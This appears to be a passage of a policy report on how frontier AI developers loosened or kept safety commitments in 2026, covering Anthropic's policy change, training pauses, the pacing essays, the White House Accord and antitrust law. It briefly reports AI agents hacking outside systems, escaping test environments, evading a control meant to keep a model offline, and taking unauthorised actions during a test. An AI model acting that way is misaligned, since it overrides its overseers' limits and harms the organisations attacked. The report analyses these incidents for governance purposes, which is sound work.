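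Its main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others carried on with weak protections, those others would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added three practical reasons in its announcement.

- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which did not prove that they were dangerous, and a longer laboratory trial took so much time that stronger models were out before it ended.
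- The US government had moved slowly on safety and cared more about competitiveness.
- Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company. RAND had described the highest level of security for a model's weights as "currently not possible".

An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic loosened its promise because it expected rivals to be careless later. It admitted that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it, had "not yet arisen". A firm in an assurance game may likewise build because it expects its rival to. Anthropic had kept the promise while that was affordable. In May 2025 it activated the stricter safeguards that the policy required for more capable models, and it says their cost was reasonable.

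Companies can also relax their rules for reasons unrelated to their rivals. According to Anthropic's version history, in October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In May 2025, the month it activated the stricter safeguards, it decided that they did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It gave technical reasons for both changes.

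Many close observers thought that Anthropic had broken its word in February, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change openly and explained it at length, and it had always called the policy a living document. But the procedure for changing the policy matters more to a rival deciding whether to rely on it. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company has to publish the new text only by the day it takes effect, so it can withdraw a promise without giving rivals time to respond. Developers who wanted others to rely on their policies could promise, say, 90 days' warning of any change.

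Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. It stated more clearly that it was free to pause whenever it thought fit, though this did not commit it to pausing. It also gave the trust a say in choosing outside reviewers.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's rules contain an exception much like the one in Anthropic's old footnote. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards they require. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew immediate criticism. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall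 risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. In 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind similarly wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

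Clauses like these protect a company from being the only one to comply. They can also make rivals more careful. In the earlier two-firm example with a 5% chance of doom, a firm that had promised to pause whatever happened would get −14 if its rival built, and the rival would get 5. If the promise lapsed as soon as the rival built, both would get −4.5, so the rival would do better to pause too and get 0. A conditional promise works like tit for tat if the firm notices the breach before its rival has gained much from it.

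With more firms, the same clause can undo the whole arrangement. Suppose each of a developer's four rivals has an independent 10% chance this year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 34%, and that one release would entitle every firm with such a clause to relax its own safeguards. The least careful developer would then set the standard for all of them, which is what Anthropic said it wanted to avoid. OpenAI's last condition limits the damage because it requires the firm to stay somewhat safer than the worst offender.

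The policies also differ in what they require when nobody knows how careful rivals are. OpenAI keeps its requirements until it has confirmed a rival's lapse, so they still apply when it is unsure. Anthropic's 2026 policy mostly works the other way round, because the company has no duty to wait if rivals are close and their safety is uncertain. It commits to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when it has strong evidence that all the competitors who have or will soon have such models can show that they have contained the danger, and it must then match them.

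That is a fair description of the industry in late 2026. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers take the fewest precautions in this situation, because the runner-up is close behind the leader. If every developer adopted Anthropic's version, each could wait for the others to prove they were being careful, and none would have to go first. Anthropic's offer in June to slow down if others verifiably did has the same weakness.

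Anthropic's February policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it. Once Anthropic meets the threshold, the policy calls for several measures, including research on security, full logs of AI development and reports on risk. It requires a delay only in the two situations above, and neither seems to have applied. Anthropic nevertheless announced a delay before the end of the month.

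### Six cases of restraint

That delay was the latest of six occasions in 2026 when a developer gave something up for the sake of safety.

| | What prompted it | How long it lasted | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic limits the release of Claude Mythos Preview (April)** | A jump in hacking ability | About two months | Sales to general customers |
| **OpenAI stops some training (July)** | Its agents hacked Hugging Face | Two weeks, longer for the largest runs | $4 million to $15 million to investigate |
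| **Anthropic stops some training (summer)** | Two incidents, one of them in a British government test | Several weeks | Unknown |
| **OpenAI stops training its most advanced models (September)** | An agent reached the internet during a test | 11 days | Unknown |
| **Moonshot removes cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training (October)** | Fear of misuse | Permanent in the published model | 9.5 points on a hacking test |
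| **Anthropic delays training its next model (November)** | No incident | At least six weeks | Time, and more than 100 staff moved to safety work |

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction on Mythos Preview cannot have hurt Anthropic much, since its revenue grew by 144% that quarter. The restriction also applied only to outsiders, so Anthropic could still use the model for research. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software flaws about seven months ahead of trend, so rivals may have had nothing comparable to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that a firm that is clearly ahead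 will show this kind of restraint.

Moonshot was behind its rivals when it left cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Because anyone can download the model and train it further, Moonshot cannot watch for misuse and block it later, as a closed developer can, so removing the material beforehand was one of its few options. The decision does not seem to have hurt Moonshot's position, because in early December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one of Artificial Analysis's indexes. It is unclear whether any rival has done the same.

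### Four interruptions to training

OpenAI's July pause was the first time it had stopped any AI development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The pause was partial. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, while the largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, were still on hold on 18 August. Experts estimate that the computing power for the investigation cost $4 million to $15 million, at most 0.15% of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. The new security measures are a heavier burden because they add about 20% to the computing power that parts of training need, so the same hardware does about a sixth less of that training.

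OpenAI's written rules may have played a part. OpenAI had found that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its Preparedness Framework committed it to pause development at that level. It said Astra was not involved in the attack. This is the best evidence that a company's own policy can make it pause, but it is not conclusive because OpenAI was also dealing with a scandal. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra was on public rankings. If that is the same model, the finding delayed it by a few months at most.

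On 20 September, another agent got out of its closed test environment and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped using its most capable models altogether until it had closed the gap and tested the repair, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) both reported on 24 October that training had resumed on 1 October. A rival that relied on the news could have believed for three weeks that OpenAI was still paused. That did no harm in this case, but a similar delay in disclosure would hide a breach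 of an agreement.

Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it too had stopped some training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the second leading developer to do so. Some people in the industry credited *Pacing the Frontier* for the pause. But Anthropic had its own incidents in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, so the two companies may simply have reacted to similar scares. OpenAI probably stopped in July without knowing that its closest rival would stop too, which suggests that a firm does not always need that assurance before it accepts a two-week delay.

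Anthropic's November delay is the hardest of the six to explain by an emergency, because Amodei said that no security incident or credible fear of one prompted it. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that "A six-week delay is very substantial", which he based on the American developers rarely being more than a few months apart. As of 5 December, rivals had had only five days to respond.

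Nolan reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. At the price of its initial public offering, that rise is worth about $105 billion. If investors require a return of 10% to 30% a year, a six-week delay in all of Anthropic's future profits should have lowered its value by $17 billion to $45 billion. Perhaps investors thought the delay made an accident or harsh regulation less likely, or took it as a sign that Anthropic felt secure in its lead. They may also have been reacting to rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence against the claim that shareholders will always punish restraint.

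### What went with loosening and with holding back

Six cases from three companies are too few to show what causes restraint. The sample is also biased, because companies announce the delays they are proud of but seldom disclose that they cut a test short. Outsiders also can't see companies' motives. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the November delay was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". But the delay also came less than two weeks after more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters, and shortly after a coalition of critics declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, so public pressure may also have influenced the decision.

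Still, the companies mostly held back when they could see the danger. Three of the four interruptions to training followed an incident, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview after measuring what it could do. Anthropic loosened its policy on dangers that were still some way off and hard for it to measure. This pattern is consistent with the models. In the earlier example, firms that were sure of a moderate hazard preferred pacing, while firms that thought the hazard might be zero or very high preferred to race. An agreement that takes effect only once a danger is proven may therefore be easy to sign, but it may also come too late.

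OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training even though they were almost level all summer. But competition featured prominently in the promises that the companies loosened. A company can estimate roughly what it will lose in two weeks, whereas those promises would have bound the companies for an unknown time, with unknown losses.

Liability and reputation probably also gave the companies reasons to pause. OpenAI's agents had attacked other organisations' systems, and some of the attacks affected American and Australian government websites. Another escape could have brought lawsuits and stricter regulation. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan observed in September that they seemed to be competing to look more careful than each other without slowing so much that they lost customers. Companies competing this way gain more from visible pauses than from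 long ones. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

Anthropic has given a rough indication of how much further it would go if its rivals had to follow. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. On its own, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Part of the difference may be ordinary caution about a new procedure. But a company that favors a longer wait for everyone than it will accept alone is behaving much as Gan's model of racing labs would predict.

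## What came of the AI leaders' call to slow down in September 2026?

The leaders of four rival developers called for slower progress on the same day, and Anthropic announced its November delay 11 weeks later. The leaders agreed that progress should slow, but they promised very different things.

### Nine hours on 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

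He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders should confirm they had. He did not mean that companies should halt training. His plan had three steps.

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes that difficult.
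- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic's only commitment concerned the evaluators. It offered them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. But he warned that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over Chinese projects, the Chinese projects would pull ahead. On the measures discussed earlier, that lead is three to seven months. So an agreement among American developers could not provide the year or two he wanted unless China joined or fell further behind.

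According to Berkowitz, Musk endorsed the essay an hour after it appeared, Altman followed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis replied at 7 p.m. Musk had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown that year. Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, with more details "soon". Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but "the details need working through". Over the next few days, Altman also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting on safety (ABC News).

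| | Agreement that cost nothing | Commitment with a cost | Request to governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei** | Progress must slow | Evaluators inside Anthropic | Make rivals admit evaluators, support limits on speed, negotiate with China |
| **Altman** | OpenAI needs to pace itself | Evaluators inside OpenAI, details to follow | Set federal safety standards |
| **Musk** | "Dario is right" | None | None |
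| **Hassabis** | The direction is correct | None | None |

Altman had also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That was a sacrifice of a kind, but he gave the interview the day before Amodei's essay came out, and postponing a share sale does not slow down AI development. By the end of the month, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

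### What costless agreement can do

Even a company that intends to race has reason to publicly support slowing down. Statements that require no sacrifice can still help in an assurance game, where doubt about its rival may be all that keeps a firm from slowing down.

In the earlier game with a 20% chance of doom, a firm needed to be at least 44% confident that its rival would pause. Suppose the firm is 35% confident and then hears the rival call for a slowdown. If firms willing to pause always make such calls and firms bent on racing make them half the time, its confidence should rise to 52%, which is enough. If firms bent on racing make them nine times in ten, it should rise only to 37%. Seeing the rival make a sacrifice that willing firms would always make, but firms bent on racing would make only one time in ten, should raise it to 84%.

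In a prisoner's dilemma such statements do little, because a firm gains by building even when it is certain that its rival has paused.

Rivals probably learned more from Musk's endorsement than from the other leaders', because he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls that year. But all four leaders had a reason to endorse a slowdown whether or not they were willing to pause. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were pressing to act on AI, and Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. A company determined to keep racing would have felt the same pressure, so its rivals should have learned little from its agreement.

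### The White House Accord

President Trump rejected the calls for new safety rules. On 12 September his adviser David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their call was either an election-season trick or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Brockman signed for the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control that each developer is meant to apply under the accord.

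- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they behave during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes what they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives everybody's reports and oversees the repairs.

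The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies already followed several of the practices, so signing required little change. She adds that such controls don't always work. OpenAI had a mechanism to keep the model behind the Hugging Face break-in off the web, but the model got around it.

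The Accord also differs from the agreements in the models, in which each firm restrains itself because the others do. Its signers wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". A company that neglects its controls breaks no promise to its rivals, and the Accord includes no agreed way for them to respond. The promise to meet regularly and set standards may be its most useful term for pacing, since rivals who already meet could also discuss how fast to develop AI, if competition law allows it.

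Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

### The second essay

On 30 November Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also announced steps Anthropic would take without waiting for a law, including a training delay and a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build later ones.

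The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic had postponed full internal use of a frontier model and paused the general release of new frontier models. The extra time had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

The 14-day wait slows research little in most circumstances, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would let them work 20% faster, the wait would set them back by about two days, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would set them back by 10 to 15. If the new model would double their speed, the setbacks would be seven days and 30 to 45 days. Amodei defends the shorter wait by arguing that even a limited delay stops researchers from using a new model to start on its successor at once.

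The pause on releases could prove much more expensive. On the assumptions used earlier, a company with Anthropic's revenue would lose about $35 billion in sales over a year if it alone held back new models for three months. The pause also makes it harder for rivals to tell whether Anthropic has slowed its research, because they will see no new public models either way. They will therefore depend more on what the evaluators report.

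Altman and Brockman published their own essay later the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. These proposals are for everyone, and the only delay at OpenAI that Lotz mentions is the one in September.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed much of the legal programme but doubted its premise. In his reading, Amodei has to believe that good engineering and moderate caution can make the danger acceptable. Mowshowitz thinks the standard Anthropic sets for others is "still woefully inadequate", and that the company makes its rivals race too by racing to set it.

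### Did anyone slow down?

Customers saw no slowdown that autumn. On 27 October the best score on Artificial Analysis's index was 58. By mid-November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose leaders had all called for slower progress, each had a model that scored higher. Moonshot, which had not joined any such call, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant, on the day of the Accord.

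A slowdown in development shows up late in model releases and can be hard to detect from them. If a company had planned in September to finish a model in 65 days and then cut its speed by a fifth, the model would arrive 16 days late, and nobody without the company's schedule could tell. Most of the work on the November models had probably been done before anyone called for restraint.

Pretraining loss, the measure of how well a model predicts text, gives an earlier signal. In November METR analysed figures OpenAI had just published and estimated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Past experience with larger models would have suggested a slowdown. The estimate supports Amodei's first reason for concern, but it is little evidence of whether OpenAI responded to him, because most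 of the period it covers came before 12 September. It also covers only one company and one kind of text, OpenAI's own code. Loss falling seven times faster doesn't mean that abilities grow seven times faster. For Anthropic, METR used other evidence and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before.

None of these figures measures the pace the companies would have kept without the call. A company can slow down compared with its own plans and still move much faster than it did the year before. If Anthropic works at twice its old speed and stops all work for six weeks, it still does in a year what would have taken 92 weeks at its old speed. The actual delay affects only the next model's pretraining, so it should reduce the year's work by less than a full stop would.

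The evaluator pledges are easier to track. Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR in October, METR published its findings in November, and Amodei says that embedded evaluators have begun work, which is quick for an arrangement that exposes a company's secrets. The arrangement's independence is disputed. Anthropic removed much of METR's most informative evidence from the published assessment, and the writer SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Altman's matching pledge would matter more to a pacing agreement than anything Anthropic does alone, because each company needs to know what is happening inside the other. The Accord's outside auditor is a weaker substitute, because an auditor can confirm that a company's controls work without learning how fast its research is moving.

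On this evidence, Anthropic has deliberately slowed part of its work. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days in September, but it did so because of an escape. There is no sign that Google or SpaceXAI changed pace, although outsiders might not know if they had.

### Assurance, self-protection or failure?

Anthropic's conduct since September looks in some ways like the start of mutual assurance. It committed to inspection without waiting for its rivals, then accepted a delay that it had said competitors could exploit. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader should take such a risk if it thinks there is a 17% chance that its rival will reciprocate. Altman copied the promise about evaluators within hours, but nobody has yet copied the delay.

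Karpf suspects that Anthropic wants rules that suit it, such as ones that make everybody adopt tests it already runs. That explanation fits the evaluators and the audits better than the November proposals. Amodei asked Congress to leave states free to pass stricter laws and insisted that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company looking for gentle treatment would be unlikely to ask for either. The waiting period might also help Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic's own version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a law written the same way would hold back the leaders while the companies behind them caught up.

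The developers never tried an agreement on speed, so the events of that autumn are not evidence that one would have collapsed. Four leaders said they wanted a slower pace, but none publicly proposed terms to the others, even though one of them said he had no need to wait for the government. Some people conclude that voluntary pacing does not work. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reports the American vice-president's remark and observes that nobody seems willing to slow down. The best evidence for this view is the 14-day wait, because Amodei thinks 60 to 90 days would be right and The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the AI race.

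The case for mutual assurance would be much stronger if OpenAI or Google accepted a comparable delay or let evaluators confirm that it had slowed. Anthropic has to decide by January whether to start training or wait longer, and it may not know by then what either company is doing.

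## Does competition law stop rivals from agreeing to slow down?

Six days after the leaders of four AI developers called for slower progress, four customers of those developers sued the companies. The customers claimed that the companies had agreed not to compete as hard as they could, which would violate the Sherman Act, a law Congress passed in 1890 to stop cartels. The companies have a good defence to this claim, but an actual agreement to slow down would be harder to defend.

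### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts take to mean agreements that unreasonably limit competition. It applies only when two or more separate companies agree. A court can infer an agreement from what they said and did, even if they signed nothing. A company that decides on its own does not break section 1, even if it expects its rivals to do the same. Anthropic was therefore free to delay its next model in November.

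Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se" (in themselves), whatever the justification. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Felstead (2026) points out that a joint pause is formally an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court could easily see that as a limit on output.

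Competition law would also have been a problem for the two bakeries that agreed to close on Sundays. In 1989 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, ruled against Detroit car dealers who had agreed to close on Saturdays and some evenings.

A good motive may not protect an agreement between rivals from competition law. In the 1970s an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their industry. AI developers who argued that competition was too dangerous would be making much the same argument. They might find a common testing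 standard easier to defend, because they could argue that customers buy more AI when they trust it, which benefits competition.

European Union law is stricter in that it also covers "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination that can include rivals telling each other their plans. But it is more flexible in letting companies defend a restrictive agreement by showing that it improves products or promotes technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restrictions are indispensable and that enough competition remains. It is uncertain whether a lower risk of catastrophe would count as a benefit. An agreement about technology alone can be illegal in the EU too. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases.

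### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of a single breach of section 1, and ask for an injunction and triple damages.

The plaintiffs allege an agreement that was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", whereas most cartels are secret. They treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer, and the replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis as acceptance. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

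The plaintiffs also allege some private contact. According to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, they say company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July, and that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for several weeks.

The plaintiffs argue that subscribers were overcharged even though no subscription price went up. They say a subscriber pays partly for continuing improvements, so if the companies agree to improve their models more slowly, the same monthly fee buys less. They call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Suppose a slowdown made a $20 subscription worth $2 a month less to 30 million people for six months. The overcharge would be $360 million, and triple damages would be $1.08 billion. Under US law, any one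 defendant could have to pay the whole sum.

The plaintiffs concede that the effect on products has not shown up yet, because models take months to develop. They argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and to release models.

The companies did not immediately comment on the suit. By 3 October all four had received the complaint but none had answered it in court. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the judge's first conference with the parties is on 23 December.

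### Was there an agreement?

The companies' best reply is that four people saying similar things in public is not an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out a suit against telephone companies that had stayed out of each other's territories, because the plaintiffs had shown only that the companies behaved alike, and each could have had its own reasons. The AI leaders had their own reasons too, with elections approaching and Congress pressing to act. None of them named a speed, a date or a penalty for going too fast. The only firm commitment, which Anthropic made and Altman copied, was to admit evaluators, and that does not limit output.

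The plaintiffs can point to a 1939 case in which film distributors all received the same letter proposing new terms for cinemas, and each could see that the others had received it too. The Supreme Court found that they had an agreement, even without direct proof that they had discussed the proposal with each other. But those distributors had then imposed terms the letter proposed, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released better models in the two months after Amodei's essay.

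Lehane's remark is more awkward for the companies, because it refers to actual cooperation. It should do them little harm if the three were discussing tests and security, but the case against them becomes much stronger if they were discussing how fast to develop AI. If the judge lets the suit go ahead, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' internal messages to find out what was discussed.

Because nobody promised to slow down if the others did, the statements are probably safe in court, but they also did little to reassure rivals.

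### Could developers lawfully agree to pause?

Felstead bases his analysis on a plan that Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and on similar models. The other developers would learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too. They would all resume once they had studied the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

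Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the plan. For each version, the table shows Felstead's view of the legal risk and how long the theory of repeated games suggests the agreement would last.

| | Who decides on a pause | Legal risk | Likely to last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Each developer, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | No, because a developer can carry on without breaking a promise |
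| **Formal agreement** | The developers together | High, and perhaps illegal per se | Yes, if they can detect and punish cheating |
| **Shared auditor** | One auditor, under a separate contract with each developer | Lower, but one developer's failed test still stops another's work | Better, because the auditor can see a breach early |
| **Legal requirement** | The government | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Yes, but it is no longer voluntary |

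Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a pause triggered by a failed test and monitored by outsiders, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the developers. But a company's lawyers have to advise it before any court rules. Signing could expose the company to years of litigation, triple damages and suits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government does not. Many lawyers would advise against signing, even if they expected to win.

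### Asking for permission

Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government did not need to take part in talks between developers but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's reply as proof of intent. If that argument succeeded, companies would be safer not asking whether a safety agreement was legal.

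Officials were mostly hostile to an exemption from competition law. On 15 September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both an exemption and more regulation, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). By early October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", meaning trying to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption that would let the companies slow down together, well beyond Amodei's waiver for conversations.

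A friendlier administration could not have solved the problem alone, because only Congress can give companies full protection. The Justice Department can tell companies in a "business review letter" whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. Such a letter does not stop customers or states from suing, so it would not have prevented *Buist*.

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room to work together on safety than the debate about an antitrust waiver implies. Under a 1984 law, for example, courts must judge a registered joint research project by the rule of reason, and its members pay single damages instead of triple if they lose. Developers could use this law for joint safety research, but it does not generally protect promises to limit each member's other research, which an agreement to slow down would require.

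Most of the antitrust experts quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. Guidance might not settle much, because the experts disagreed about the law. Some thought courts could judge genuine safety cooperation under the rule of reason. Another objected that this would trade competition for safety, which the engineers' case arguably forbids.

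### Why lasting agreements are the riskiest

Cartels last longer when their members share plans, watch each other, punish cheats and compensate those who lose most. An agreement to slow down would need the same practices, and each creates legal risk.

- **Sharing plans.** A developer that knows its rivals' training schedules can tell when one of them departs from the agreed pace. Rivals that want to limit output illegally exchange the same kind of information.
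- **Watching.** An inspector who reports that a company has exceeded a limit also supplies evidence that the companies had agreed on one.
- **Punishing.** If the other members refuse to share research with a cheat, they show that the promise was binding. The joint refusal can also be an illegal boycott.
- **Compensating.** A joint pause would hurt OpenAI more than Google, which can live on its advertising profits. Google could pay OpenAI to stay in the agreement, but regulators have spent years fighting drug makers that paid rivals to delay cheaper versions of their medicines.

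In the earlier repeated game, the risk of a lawsuit can cancel the benefit of inspections. A firm gained T = 5 by cheating, R = 3 if both firms paused and P = 1 if both raced, so it needed a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep its word. Suppose inspectors catch cheating sooner, which cuts T to 4 and lowers the threshold to 0.33. If the inspections also make a lawsuit more likely, at an expected cost of 0.5 for each period in which the firm keeps the agreement, R falls to 2.5. The threshold then returns to 0.5, and the agreement is as hard to keep as it was without inspectors.

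Legal risk also gives a company a respectable excuse to leave an agreement. If OpenAI withdrew from a pause and cited legal advice, Anthropic could not easily tell whether that was the real reason.

Careful design can reduce the conflict with competition law. If an auditor told the companies only whether each had complied, they would not need to see one another's plans. Alaga and Schuett also suggest that a third party could ease some of the antitrust concerns. But as Felstead points out, the companies would still have promised to limit their own work when a rival's model failed a test.

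### The case for keeping the law strict

Companies have used safety as a cover for limiting competition before. One of the Chamber's experts warned of the "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the developers' request for an exemption "a ruse". Slower progress is also not always safer. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American car makers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce pollution, and the companies settled without admitting it.

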